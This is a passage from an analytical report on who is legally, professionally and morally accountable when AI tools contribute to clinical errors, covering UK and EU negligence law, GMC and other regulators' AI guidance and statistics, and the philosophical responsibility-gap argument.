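Lawyers reached much the same conclusion before these tools were common. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes an analysis of eight scenarios, which found that doctors would be liable only if they departed from the standard of care. A doctor who follows ordinary practice is therefore fairly safe from liability, even when the AI has correctly recommended something better.

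Lawyers disagree most about whether clinicians are liable when they follow a tool that turns out to be wrong. JMW's *AI in the NHS* says that liability depends on whether the doctor relied on the tool reasonably, and that other doctors' views would help to settle this. Counsel's *AI new frontiers in clinical negligence* suggests that using AI may be more like referring a patient to a specialist than supervising a junior doctor. If so, clinicians could often accept the output without repeating the work.

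The comparison fits the CT tool poorly. Doctors refer patients to specialists for expertise they lack, but hospitals employ radiologists to read scans. A specialist can also explain a surprising opinion and be sued for a careless one. The taskforce is stricter and warns that professionals who fail to oversee AI output properly may be found negligent.

Berz gives examples of when relying on an AI tool would be hard to justify. A clinician might use the tool on a kind of patient it was never tested on, or ignore instructions about when to verify its output. Some tools highlight the part of an image that most influenced their result, and a clinician should be suspicious if that area has nothing to do with the suspected condition.

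### Must doctors use or follow better machines?

In 2019, the law professor Michael Froomkin and colleagues argued that once machines are demonstrably better than people at diagnosis, "malpractice law will require the use of the superior technology" in some areas of medicine (quoted in Berz).

Existing doctrine supports this. If a tool is cheap, available and clearly better at finding bleeds, a body of radiologists who refuse to use it may have no logical basis for refusing, and *Bolitho* would not protect them. The taskforce says that a radiologist could face criticism for not using an AI system that finds tumours effectively.

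Others think this is coming but has not happened yet. The economist Anton Korinek, quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation*, says there must first be an established consensus that using AI is best practice. The law professor Sara Gerke told Physicians Practice (2026) that AI could eventually redefine the standard of care.

Berz argues that AI's statistical superiority alone can't create a duty to use or follow it. A tool that performs well in testing may do badly in a hospital whose patients are different. Berz cites research in which models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. Good average results can also hide poor results for a minority of patients, who would be harmed by a rule that doctors must defer to AI. But she also cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of AI models were more accurate than 85 percent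 of doctors. Groups that combined people and AI did best, which supports using AI as a second opinion more than it supports obeying it.

For Berz, a duty to use a tool arises only when:

- it has the regulatory approval needed for lawful use;
- a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments and technology for the NHS, has endorsed it; and
- clinicians can find out beforehand what it is for, what data it learned from and where it performs poorly.

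A duty to follow a particular output also requires that the clinician be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the tool produced it.

When these conditions hold, Berz would expect doctors to use the tool or explain why they didn't. Acceptable reasons might be that the tool was unavailable, the patient refused or the case fell outside what the tool was designed for, but a general unease about AI would not be enough. Departing from the tool's advice would not be negligent in itself, but the doctor would need a clinical reason.

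Berz explains that English law holds all doctors to the standard of a competent practitioner, so a weak radiologist can't use their own weakness as a defence. She also says a claimant would have to show that the AI was better than the particular doctor, since doctors vary in skill. Given the competence standard, that argument helps only an unusually good radiologist, who might reasonably trust their own judgement over the software.

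The requirement for an intelligible explanation is also debatable. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. Berz replies that drug regulation provides more assurance than AI testing does so far. That is a good reason for caution now, but it would be a weaker one if hospitals tested AI tools as rigorously as companies test drugs.

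Berz gives the better account of present law, in which doctors have no general duty to follow AI. Froomkin and colleagues may well be right about how the law will change, at least for tools that provide a second check on a doctor's reading. Requiring a radiologist to look at a flag is a modest demand, much smaller than requiring them to report a bleed they can't see. Nothing in the taskforce's tumour example would require the latter.

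### Causation

A patient who proves a breach must often also show that careful treatment would probably have prevented the injury. In the CT case, this means showing that a careful radiologist would have reported the bleed, that the doctor would then have withheld t-PA, and that the patient would not have suffered the brain damage.

Suppose the patient proves the first two points, and experts agree that 40 of every 100 patients with the same kind of bleed would escape serious brain damage if they weren't given t-PA, while the other 60 would suffer it anyway. Following the AI would have given the patient a 40 percent chance of avoiding the injury. Civil courts decide such questions on the balance of probabilities, so the patient needs more than 50 percent. The claim for the brain damage therefore fails, however careless the radiologist was.

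If the figure were 51 percent, the patient could recover compensation for the whole injury, not just 51 percent of it. The House of Lords took this all-or-nothing approach in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), when it rejected a claim by a patient whose chance of a cure had fallen from 42 to 25 percent because his cancer was diagnosed late. Some American states do compensate patients for a lost chance. Even in England, the patient in the CT case could still claim for any extra damage that the drug probably caused, if doctors could distinguish it from the damage the original bleed would have caused anyway.

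A figure above 50 percent doesn't guarantee success either. Berz points out that judges are reluctant to treat statistics about a population as proof of what happened to one person. They want an explanation that connects the figures to this patient, such as one based on the size and position of the bleed.

Causation is even harder to prove if the complaint is that nobody used AI, because the patient must then prove what the tool would have found. Clyde & Co warns that this may be difficult to reproduce. It is probably harder if the developer has since updated the software. The taskforce suggests that experts could fill some gaps by experiment, such as running the old scan through the tool.

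English courts sometimes relax the ordinary rule when several parties' breaches combined to cause a single harm. It may then be enough that each made a "material contribution" to the harm. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why this can't apply to AI. It could help the patient if, say, a careless reading and a badly designed hospital procedure together led to the injection.

The taskforce also raises the possibility that a court could relax the test for causation when the opacity of AI means nobody can establish what would otherwise have happened. The House of Lords did something similar in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), where it allowed claimants to succeed by showing that a breach had materially increased their risk of harm. Berz is more cautious, because the Supreme Court has since confined *Fairchild* to narrow circumstances. This approach would also be an odd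 way to solve the 40 percent problem, which comes from uncertainty about how the bleed would have developed, not from the software.

### Missing records

Whether the patient can prove any of this depends heavily on what the hospital recorded about when the flag appeared, what it showed, who saw it and why the radiologist dismissed it. The hospital and the developer control most of this information.

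Courts can draw adverse inferences against a party that fails to keep evidence it should have kept. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had not carried out required noise assessments, so the Court of Appeal judged the employee's evidence generously and the employer's critically. The taskforce thinks a court might do the same if a developer did not record certain inputs, or a professional did not write down why they trusted an output, when they should have.

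The principle has limits. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court refused to draw the inference the claimant wanted from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to keep it. The burden of proof also stays with the patient. Berz argues that the case for an inference is strongest where regulations expressly require someone to log the AI's output, and that clinicians should also record how they interpreted it.

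In the CT case, a brief note that the flag matched a harmless calcium deposit would let the court assess the radiologist's reason for dismissing the flag. Without the note, the court might doubt whether the radiologist had looked at the flagged area.

### Hospitals

An employer is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence. If the radiologist worked for the hospital and was negligent, the patient can claim against the hospital without proving that any manager did anything wrong. Vicarious liability doesn't cover the software's own errors, because it applies only to the wrongdoing of another legal person.

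Hospitals also owe patients a non-delegable duty, so they remain liable for work they pass to someone else. The taskforce's final statement, unlike its draft, applies this to AI. In its example, an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool can't escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect, because diagnosis is part of the care the trust undertook to provide. Mishcon de Reya reports that such a trust is likely to be liable even if it wasn't negligent in allowing staff to use the AI.

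This could fill an important gap where a tool is wrong but the clinicians relied on it reasonably. If a hospital sends samples to an outside laboratory, a court can ask whether the laboratory was careless, but software can't be careless, so the court would need a different test. It could ask whether the output was worse than a competent radiologist's report, or it could hold the hospital liable for any harmful error, which would be close to strict liability. The taskforce's example doesn't settle which test would apply.

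A hospital may also be negligent in its own right. Counsel suggests that hospitals could have duties to audit, test and maintain AI systems, much as they do for other equipment. Conventus Law's *New world order* considers a claim that a hospital bought a tool carelessly, but treats it as a last resort because the patient would need the supplier's evidence and the hospital's audit data. In the CT case, it would probably be easier to show that the hospital had no procedure for disagreements between the tool and the radiologist, or had never trained its staff to interpret a flag.

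A hospital that pays the patient may be able to recover some of the money from the developer. Clyde & Co says the hospital would need either a suitable term in its contract or a claim under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets one party liable for an injury seek a share of the compensation from another.

### Developers

The patient in the CT case would find it hard to hold the developer liable because the tool was right. The patient would have to show some other fault, perhaps that constant false alarms had led radiologists to discount the flags, or that the display made a serious warning look trivial. Claims against developers are more likely to succeed when the tool was wrong, particularly if no clinician was negligent.

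One obstacle is the learned intermediary doctrine. Makers of prescription drugs and medical devices usually can't speak to patients directly, so courts let them meet their duty to warn by adequately informing the doctor. The taskforce cites *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), a Canadian case about a ruptured breast implant, as an example of how liability can divide between a doctor and a supplier. The manufacturer lost because it had not properly warned the surgeon about the risk of rupture.

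Applied to AI, the doctrine would protect a developer that clearly told clinicians how often its tool fails and on which patients. Such a warning may be hard to write well. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* points out that developers must disclose uncertainty and known weaknesses without exaggerating the risks or making the tool useless. It is also unclear whether a warning counts if it reached the hospital's purchasing department but not the radiologist.

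Licence terms can also protect developers. In *Sampson v HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a US case about software for preventing heart disease, the licence gave a clinic final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses. The court held that the developer therefore owed no duty of care over those matters. Hogan Lovells suggests similar contracts could help AI companies defend themselves.

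The result is hard on patients, who never see or agree to the licence. The licence may also protect developers less than it appears to. The more a company's marketing encourages clinicians to rely on its tool, the less convincingly the company can claim that clinicians bear all the responsibility. And a licence term about who makes the diagnosis doesn't obviously excuse a developer that concealed a known fault.

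Product liability could avoid some of these problems, since patients often don't have to prove that the producer was careless. But American courts have been reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, and English law has a similar difficulty under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Clyde & Co thinks that scanning equipment with built-in AI might count as a product, but that a chatbot probably would not. Patients could therefore have weaker rights if their hospital bought the bleed detector as a separate program than if it came built into the scanner. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the definition of a product.

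### European Union law

The EU has removed this uncertainty for new products. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules and expressly treats software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products marketed from that date, so older tools generally stay under the old rules. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if the company was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses.

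Patients must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. A tool is not defective merely because it missed one bleed, since no test catches every case. The directive makes proof easier by letting courts order a company to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely but that technical complexity makes excessively difficult to prove. These rules would not help the patient much in the CT case, where the flag was correct.

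In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that socialist and green members of the European Parliament called for its return in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said that the AI Act was enough. Even if the directive had passed, it might have done little for the patient in the CT case, because, as Berz notes, the proposal treated cases in which a clinician acts on AI advice as raising no special difficulties. Patients who sue doctors or hospitals in the EU still depend mainly on national negligence law.

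The AI Act mostly imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs, and it gives injured patients no right to compensation. Hospitals that deploy high-risk systems will have to arrange human oversight, monitor how the systems perform and keep their automatic logs for at least six months. These duties start on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, a category that includes most AI medical devices (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The postponement to that date became law on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

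The AI Act's duties on medical devices could change again before they take effect. In 2026, industry groups failed to get devices exempted from the Act's high-risk rules, but Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a pending proposal that would make the EU's medical device rules the main framework and limit how far the AI Act applies.

Hospitals that deploy AI already have a duty to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of it. The duty was stronger before the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), when deployers had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI.

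A breach of the AI Act could still help a patient win a claim under national law. Berz gives the example of Germany, where people can claim damages if someone injures them by breaching a statute designed to protect them. The logging rule may be less useful than it sounds, because it only requires hospitals to keep logs for at least six months. After that, a hospital could lawfully delete the record of the flag before the patient's family has found a lawyer.

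## What do professional regulators demand, and how do they enforce it?

Even if the radiologist won the negligence case, anyone, including the patient's family, could still complain to the General Medical Council (GMC), which keeps the UK's register of doctors. The GMC considers whether the doctor should go on working, but it can't award compensation. An independent tribunal can suspend doctors or strike them off the register.

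### Judging fitness to practise

The General Medical Council's *Fitness to Practise Annual Statistics Report 2025* (2026) describes fitness to practise as a professional's ability to practise safely and maintain public confidence in the profession. The GMC sets out what it expects in a code called *Good medical practice*. Doctors help to decide whether a colleague has fallen below it, because after an investigation a medically qualified case examiner and a lay one choose the outcome together.

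A tribunal mainly considers whether the doctor's practice is a problem now. In the 2026 High Court case *General Medical Council & Anor v Dr Andre J Grajn*, the tribunal had looked for "evidence of insight, remediation and the likelihood of repetition". Suppose two radiologists miss the same bleed. The one who has since reviewed every scan on which they and the AI tool disagreed is much more likely to keep working without restrictions than the one who insists that the tool's flags are worthless.

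The GMC's decision makers also weigh the seriousness of the concern and its context, including the doctor's working environment, according to Clinical Services Journal's *New GMC guidance on handling of fitness to practise concerns*. A radiologist could therefore point out that the hospital expected them to read too many scans per shift.

Some features of the process make sense only if its purpose is to protect the public. A case solely about a doctor's health never ends in removal from the register. In rare cases, a tribunal can also find that a doctor's fitness is impaired but impose no sanction because the doctor has already put things right. But public confidence is itself a reason to act, so a doctor who is unlikely to repeat a mistake can still face suspension, which may feel much like punishment to them.

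### What regulators say about AI

Regulators have mostly applied their existing standards to AI. The General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* is a short set of questions and answers about how *Good medical practice* applies to AI. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) is more specific and covers diagnostic tools and software that drafts clinical notes or manages a doctor's inbox. The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), which regulates pharmacists, pharmacy technicians and pharmacies in Great Britain, published a position statement on 20 April 2026, which The Pharmaceutical Journal summarised in *Pharmacy regulator publishes AI position statement* (2026).

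In the United States, each state has its own medical board. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) supports them but can't license or discipline anyone, so its advice matters only as far as boards adopt it. Its main guidance on AI is *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). The New Mexico Medical Board (2025) has reused some of the document's wording in a policy that holds licensees responsible for the care they provide.

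| Regulator or federation | Checking and recording | Telling patients | Expectations of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Medical Council | Use professional judgement, work within one's competence, and report incidents in which software puts someone at risk | Discuss the technology, its uncertainties and the alternatives | Whoever creates, tests or updates a tool remains responsible for that work |
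| Medical Council of New Zealand | Check output "as far as is reasonably practicable"; record AI that influences a decision | Tell patients explicitly about high-risk AI; get consent if AI plays a significant role in their care | Employers and medical colleges should support training |
| General Pharmaceutical Council | Review output for errors, bias and misleading information | Explain how AI is being used; seek consent where necessary | Pharmacy owners should arrange training, governance and monitoring |
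| FSMB | Apply human judgement to any output; record how it affected care | Disclose when and how AI is used; get consent before using a tool | Hospitals should give doctors training and performance reports; boards should be able to audit tools |

All four agree that the professional stays responsible for the decision. Under the New Zealand guidance, which is the most concrete, registration belongs to an individual doctor, who can't transfer it to an AI system or have a chatbot or avatar impersonate them in medical practice.

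The FSMB goes furthest, saying that physicians should be held accountable for any harms that occur when they use AI. This is better understood as ruling out the excuse that the computer was to blame. Read literally, it would make a radiologist answer for a software fault that nobody could have noticed. The narrower reading fits the FSMB's repeated references to the standard of care, and its statement that a board's scrutiny should depend on how risky the tool is and how closely its function resembles practising medicine.

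Many doctors seem to accept the shared rule. In interviews for the General Medical Council, described in its *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*, many said they felt confident overriding an AI system and that they remained ultimately responsible for patients. But many were unsure which of the technologies they used counted as AI. The New Zealand guidance expects doctors to know this, and a doctor who doesn't can hardly check the output or tell the patient about it.

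### How much checking is enough?

None of the four says how much checking a professional must do. The answer may seem obvious for a head scan, because the radiologist has to read the images anyway, but it is much less obvious for software that sorts a doctor's inbox and flags test results that look urgent. The software saves no time if the doctor opens every message to check the sorting, but if the doctor opens only the messages marked urgent, an abnormal result could sit unread for a week. New Zealand's "reasonably practicable" allows something in between, such as regularly checking a sample, but the guidance doesn't say whether that is enough.

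How much a radiologist can practicably check also depends on the time allowed per scan, which the hospital controls. The GMC tells doctors to raise a concern if they think a system may put patients at risk, so a radiologist who accepts an unsafe workload without saying so may also be open to criticism for staying silent.

Record-keeping rules are stricter for doctors who overrule AI than for those who follow it. In New Zealand, a doctor who follows a recommendation should note that AI influenced the decision. A doctor who rejects one must also record why, if this has significant implications for the patient. The FSMB asks doctors to be ready to explain why they followed AI, but to document why they departed from it. Doctors can therefore avoid some paperwork by agreeing with the software, which could encourage automation bias. Regulators could reduce this risk by asking for a brief reason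 whenever the decision is serious, whether the doctor follows the AI or rejects it.

Doctors may also struggle to explain what the software did. The FSMB accepts that some algorithms are too complex to follow step by step, but it still expects a doctor to offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how the tool reached its output. In the CT case, the radiologist might say that the tool had probably reacted to a harmless calcium deposit. That could be right, but it is a guess, and a confident guess may sound better to a board than an honest admission of ignorance. The New Zealand guidance calls for only a general understanding of the tool's purpose, capabilities and limitations, which is more realistic and easier for a board to test.

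The FSMB defends general principles by arguing that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules about particular uses. That is a fair objection to rules about individual products, but it doesn't explain why regulators say so little about recurring situations, such as what to do when a tool and a specialist disagree and the patient needs treatment within minutes. Some doctors interviewed for the GMC wanted more guidance from regulators. Without it, doctors may not learn how much checking is enough until an expert criticises them after a patient is injured.

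### A complaint to the General Medical Council

Suppose the patient's family complains to the GMC about the radiologist. The table sets out the main stages and their results in 2025.

| Stage | What happens | Results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | GMC staff decide whether the concern is serious enough to investigate | 13,465 decisions: 12,146 closed, 291 referred to an employer or responsible officer, 997 sent for investigation and 31 awaiting further enquiries |
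| Investigation | The GMC collects records, witness statements and expert reports, then two case examiners decide the outcome | 679 decisions: 309 with no action, 16 with advice, 110 warnings, 60 agreed restrictions on practice and 184 referrals to a tribunal |
| Tribunal | An independent panel hears the evidence and decides whether the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired | 160 outcomes: 48 removals from the register, 68 suspensions, 7 sets of conditions and 37 other results |

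At triage, the GMC doesn't usually tell the doctor about the complaint. If the information is unclear, it may first make a limited enquiry, perhaps by asking for the scan and the radiologist's report. At that point it informs both the doctor and the employer. Of the 554 cases that went through this step in 2025, 56 went on to a full investigation.

During an investigation, the GMC shows the doctor the evidence and asks for their comments. It may wait for the police or a coroner to finish their inquiries. If the doctor might be dangerous in the meantime, a separate tribunal can impose temporary restrictions without deciding whether the allegations are true. The tribunal heard 350 new cases in 2025, imposing conditions in 229 and suspensions in 55.

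The final hearing takes place at the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service, which operates separately from the GMC's investigators. Both sides can appeal to the courts. The GMC appeals when it thinks a decision was too lenient to protect patients, professional standards or public confidence. The courts decided four of its appeals in 2025 and allowed three.

The GMC closed about 90 percent of concerns at triage and investigated about 7 percent. These totals can't be used to calculate a doctor's chance of being struck off, because they count decisions made during the year and don't follow the same cases from start to finish. For many doctors who faced a tribunal in 2025, the complaints would have been made in earlier years.

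A doctor may have done something wrong even if the GMC closes the complaint at triage. Members of the public raised 80 percent of the concerns, and research for the GMC suggests that people are often unsure where to complain about health care. A hospital, for example, may be better placed to deal with rudeness or a long wait. Triage decisions rose by 25 percent in 2025, the largest annual increase in 20 years, and the GMC doesn't fully understand why.

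Few tribunal cases resemble the CT case. More than 90 percent in 2025 involved misconduct, criminal convictions or both, and the GMC's examples of serious concerns include sexual assault, violence, dishonesty, and gross negligence or recklessness that puts patients at risk of serious harm. A radiologist who studied the images carefully and made an honest mistake would probably not reach a tribunal, although errors in a single episode of care can lead to one, as they did for the trainee paediatrician Hadiza Bawa-Garba. The risk would be higher for a radiologist who never opened the images, and highest for one who then altered the record to suggest that they had, because the case would then be about dishonesty.

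### The first complaints about AI

The trade publication HSJ (2026) reported in July that the GMC had received eight complaints alleging that doctors misused AI in 2025, and six more, about five doctors, in the first half of 2026. Two of the 2025 complaints led to investigations, one closed and one still open in July, and the other six from that year ended at triage. The Nursing and Midwifery Council, which regulates nurses in the UK, had four referrals in 2025 and one so far in 2026. One of the five went to a full investigation.

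The eight complaints amount to about one for every 1,700 triage decisions the GMC made that year. A quarter of them led to an investigation, well above the usual 7 percent, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

The figures also don't show that clinicians rarely misuse AI. In an Alan Turing Institute survey of nearly 1,000 UK doctors, carried out before the GMC interviews, 29 percent had used AI in the previous year. A family that doesn't know about the flag might report only a missed bleed, and the regulator would count that as an AI complaint only if someone there asked about the software. *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (Sherman, 2026), a presentation by an FSMB lawyer speaking in a personal capacity, urges American regulators to check whether their procedures would recognise such a complaint.

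### American medical boards

No US medical board appears to have publicly disciplined a doctor over AI, although with dozens of separate boards a case could go unnoticed. Sherman reports that 24 of 63 medical boards have had AI on their agendas since 2023, but that most have done little more than become aware of it. Lawyers, by contrast, have already faced sanctions for citing cases that AI invented.

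Discipline also varies by state. *Georgia medical board among weakest in nation* (Teegardin, 2026) describes a study by the consumer group Public Citizen, which found that only one state's board imposed serious sanctions on doctors less often than Georgia's. Two doctors in different states who misuse the same tool in the same way could therefore face quite different risks of discipline.

The FSMB's 2024 guidance assumes that a doctor uses the AI tool. According to *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026), the FSMB now plans to develop recommendations or model guidelines for tools that do clinical work with little or no supervision by a doctor. Sherman expects a report in April 2027.

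A dispute in Utah shows why the boards want this. In January 2026, the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The state's medical board learned of the agreement only after the system had gone live. In April, it argued that every renewal requires clinical judgement about doses, side effects and drug interactions, and recommended that the state suspend the programme immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

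The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still approving each renewal before it reached a pharmacy, that medical specialists had reviewed the plan, and that the board's role was only advisory. The doctor's approval was a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it is a weaker answer to the board's broader objection, because in later phases doctors would review renewals only after the AI had issued them, and eventually only a random sample. The state, not the medical board, has the power to cancel the pilot if it proves unsafe.

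### Developers and hospitals

The radiologist in the CT case could lose their licence, but the engineer who set the tool's threshold doesn't have one. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) identifies this as one of several differences between medicine and AI development. In most countries, software developers don't need a licence to work. Professional associations such as the ACM and the IEEE can expel members who break their codes of ethics, but expelled members can keep working.

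A professional code may achieve little if no one enforces it. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the ACM's code had little effect on software engineers' everyday decisions, and an analysis of earlier research that found codes affected unethical behaviour only when organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

Mittelstadt proposed licensing developers, beginning with those who build high-risk systems or systems for the public sector. It is odd to license radiologists but not the people who build software to do part of a radiologist's job. But professional discipline works best when regulators can separate one person's conduct from everyone else's, and Mittelstadt acknowledged that this is rarely possible when a large team from different fields builds a system.

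Individual AI developers still need no general licence. Since 2019, lawmakers have placed more duties on companies, as the EU has done with the AI Act and its new product liability rules. This fits another of Mittelstadt's recommendations, to pay more attention to the ethics of organisations. But placing duties on companies leaves a gap when one person behaves badly. An engineer who knowingly concealed a fault could move to a competitor, whereas a doctor who had been struck off could not simply move to another hospital.

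Developers who are also doctors are an exception. The GMC expects anyone involved in creating, testing or updating a tool to remain responsible for that work, and it can enforce this against people on its register. If a radiologist working for the developer approved a test they knew to be inadequate, the GMC could take action against them, but not against an engineer who approved the same test.

The GMC also can't discipline a hospital for buying a poor tool or failing to plan for disagreements, because it regulates only individuals. It might pursue a doctor who sat on the purchasing committee, but not a finance director on the same committee. The FSMB says that hospitals should give doctors reports on how well a tool performs, but American medical boards can't discipline a hospital that doesn't.

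Pharmacy regulation avoids this limit. The GPhC regulates pharmacies as well as the people who work in them, and it wants owners and superintendent pharmacists to carry out due diligence on AI tools, as Pharmacy Business reports. It can therefore examine both a pharmacist's failure to check an output and the owner's decision to buy the tool.

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), not the GMC, approves medical devices. A national commission on regulating AI in health care made its recommendations on 10 September 2026 (*Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). They include monitoring devices throughout their use, giving the public access to safety information and strengthening powers to protect patients, according to Pathology in Practice's *Report sets out blueprint to accelerate safe AI adoption in UK healthcare*. The government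 has promised a formal response. Better monitoring could reveal that a tool raises too many false alarms, but someone would still need the power to ask a hospital why it bought the tool and kept using it.

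## When is a person morally accountable for what an AI system helped decide?

The General Medical Council could close the complaint about the radiologist, and a court could dismiss the negligence claim, but the family might still believe that the radiologist wronged the patient. Whether the family is right is a moral question. Most philosophers would ask how much the radiologist knew and how much control they had over what happened. AI can reduce both, so some philosophers think it causes harms for which nobody is to blame.

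### Control and knowledge

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) explain in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they controlled it and understood well enough what they were doing and what was likely to follow. These two conditions go back to Aristotle. Loss of control caused by recklessness is no excuse, nor is ignorance caused by negligence.

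Philosophers disagree about what control involves. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) describes one view on which a person must have intended the outcome to have control over it. On another, from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, the action must come from the person's own ways of thinking, which must be able to respond to moral reasons. The second view suits medicine better, since almost nobody intends a medical error. The radiologist in the CT case didn't mean to hurt anyone, but they used their own judgement to read the scan, and would presumably have reported a bleed if they had seen one.

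In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson approached responsibility through the way people react to each other. We expect some goodwill and care from other people and resent those who don't show it, so blame is a kind of demand. This explains why excuses work. A doctor who could not have known about a patient's allergy has not shown a lack of care. It also explains why resenting software, which has no goodwill to withhold, is pointless. Goetze compares such resentment to the Persian king Xerxes having the sea whipped for bad weather.

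The two conditions, control and knowledge, are still needed because people can make unfair demands. A family might demand that no radiologist ever miss a bleed. The conditions help explain why a radiologist who misses one doesn't always deserve blame.

### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Gary Watson distinguished two kinds of moral responsibility, and David Shoemaker later distinguished three. An act is attributable to someone if it expresses their own values or commitments. They are answerable for it if others can fairly ask for their reasons. They are accountable, or blameworthy, for it if others can fairly blame them. This sense of "accountable" is narrower than Bovens's.

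Two radiologists who both miss the bleed can differ in these respects.

| Sense | Studied the images but misread them | Never opened the images |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | The report was their own work, but the mistake reveals little about what they value | The report suggests that they cared too little about the patient's safety |
| Answerability | They should explain what they saw and why they discounted the flag | They should explain, but have no good reason to offer |
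| Accountability (blameworthiness) | Probably not to blame if they took proper care | To blame |

Not everyone accepts this division. Angela Smith thinks a single concept of responsibility is enough, as Königs (2022) notes in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*. Porter and colleagues use two senses of responsibility and treat answerability as part of attributability, because being the author of an act makes it fair to ask someone for their reasons. They add that even when someone has fallen short, openly blaming them may be unwise, for instance in a hospital that needs staff to report their mistakes.

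Much of the disagreement about AI comes from confusing the duty to explain with blameworthiness.

### A clinician using an opaque system

Habli and colleagues use the example of AI Clinician, a prototype from Imperial College London for treating sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give these patients fluids and, if their blood pressure stays too low, drugs called vasopressors. Around 20 percent of the patients the system is meant for die within 90 days. AI Clinician analyses 48 features in a patient's electronic record and recommends doses of both treatments for each four-hour period. Its developers trained it on past patients' records, with the aim of avoiding death. At the time, nobody had used its recommendations to treat a patient.

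The clinician controls whether to give the recommended dose, but can't change how the system reaches its recommendation or be sure that it reflects their aims. The system bases each recommendation only on the patient's current state, so it might suggest a sudden change in vasopressor dose that doctors would normally avoid. Some fluid losses can't be recorded electronically, and the system could recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged.

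Other people can also make a tool difficult to refuse. In *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023) imagine a clinician whose hospital has bought an AI system on official advice, whose insurer expects them to use it and whose patient wants them to. The clinician could still refuse, but less freely than if they were choosing alone.

The clinician's knowledge is weaker too, because they often can't tell why the system recommended a dose. They may not be able to check the dose against an agreed answer, because doctors disagree about the best balance of fluids and vasopressors. The system might also base its recommendation on a wildly abnormal blood result that a clinician would dismiss as a laboratory error.

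Software that agrees with a clinician can give false reassurance. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites research estimating that clinicians wrongly accept AI's confirmation of their first impression in 5 to 30 percent of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are. Systems that explain their output did little to reduce this error.

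Habli and colleagues think clinicians face a dilemma. The system adds little if they work out the right treatment themselves, but if they accept its advice blindly, they give up still more control and knowledge. This is a real problem, but clinicians can take a middle course by checking for the particular things the system can't detect. Looking at a patient for signs of excess fluid, for example, takes far less time than planning the treatment from scratch. However, this only works if the clinician knows what the system can't detect.

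If a clinician doesn't know something because they never read the instructions, whether their ignorance excuses them depends on how it came about. Goetze describes two accounts of when ignorance is blameworthy. Michael Zimmerman holds that it is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier act the person knew was wrong, such as skipping the training while knowing they ought to attend. George Sher thinks people can be to blame without ever having realised they were doing wrong, if the ignorance comes from their own beliefs, desires and habits.

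Sher's account fits medicine better. Patients rely on clinicians to find out about the tools they use, and a clinician who has never wondered about a tool's limits seems more careless than one who wondered but put off finding out. But if the hospital provided no training and the developer never disclosed the weakness, the clinician's ignorance isn't negligent, and most of the blame belongs elsewhere.

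The radiologist in the CT case has a weaker excuse than a clinician who follows AI Clinician. The radiologist didn't know why the tool had flagged the scan, but had the images, the training to read them and the final say over the report. The software's opacity therefore explains little about why the radiologist missed the bleed.

### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that AI leaves some harms without anybody to blame dates from 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, considered machines that learn. It can be set out in seven steps:

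1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they knew enough about its behaviour and had enough control over it.
2. The makers of learning machines can't fully predict or control them, because the machines change with use and have to make mistakes in order to learn.
3. Users often can't supervise these machines, because the machines have information that users lack, or work too fast.
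4. Therefore, learning machines cause some harms that nobody could foresee or control well enough.
5. Therefore, it would be unfair to hold anybody responsible for those harms.
6. Society won't give up learning machines, because simpler machines can't do the same work.
7. Therefore, society faces a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

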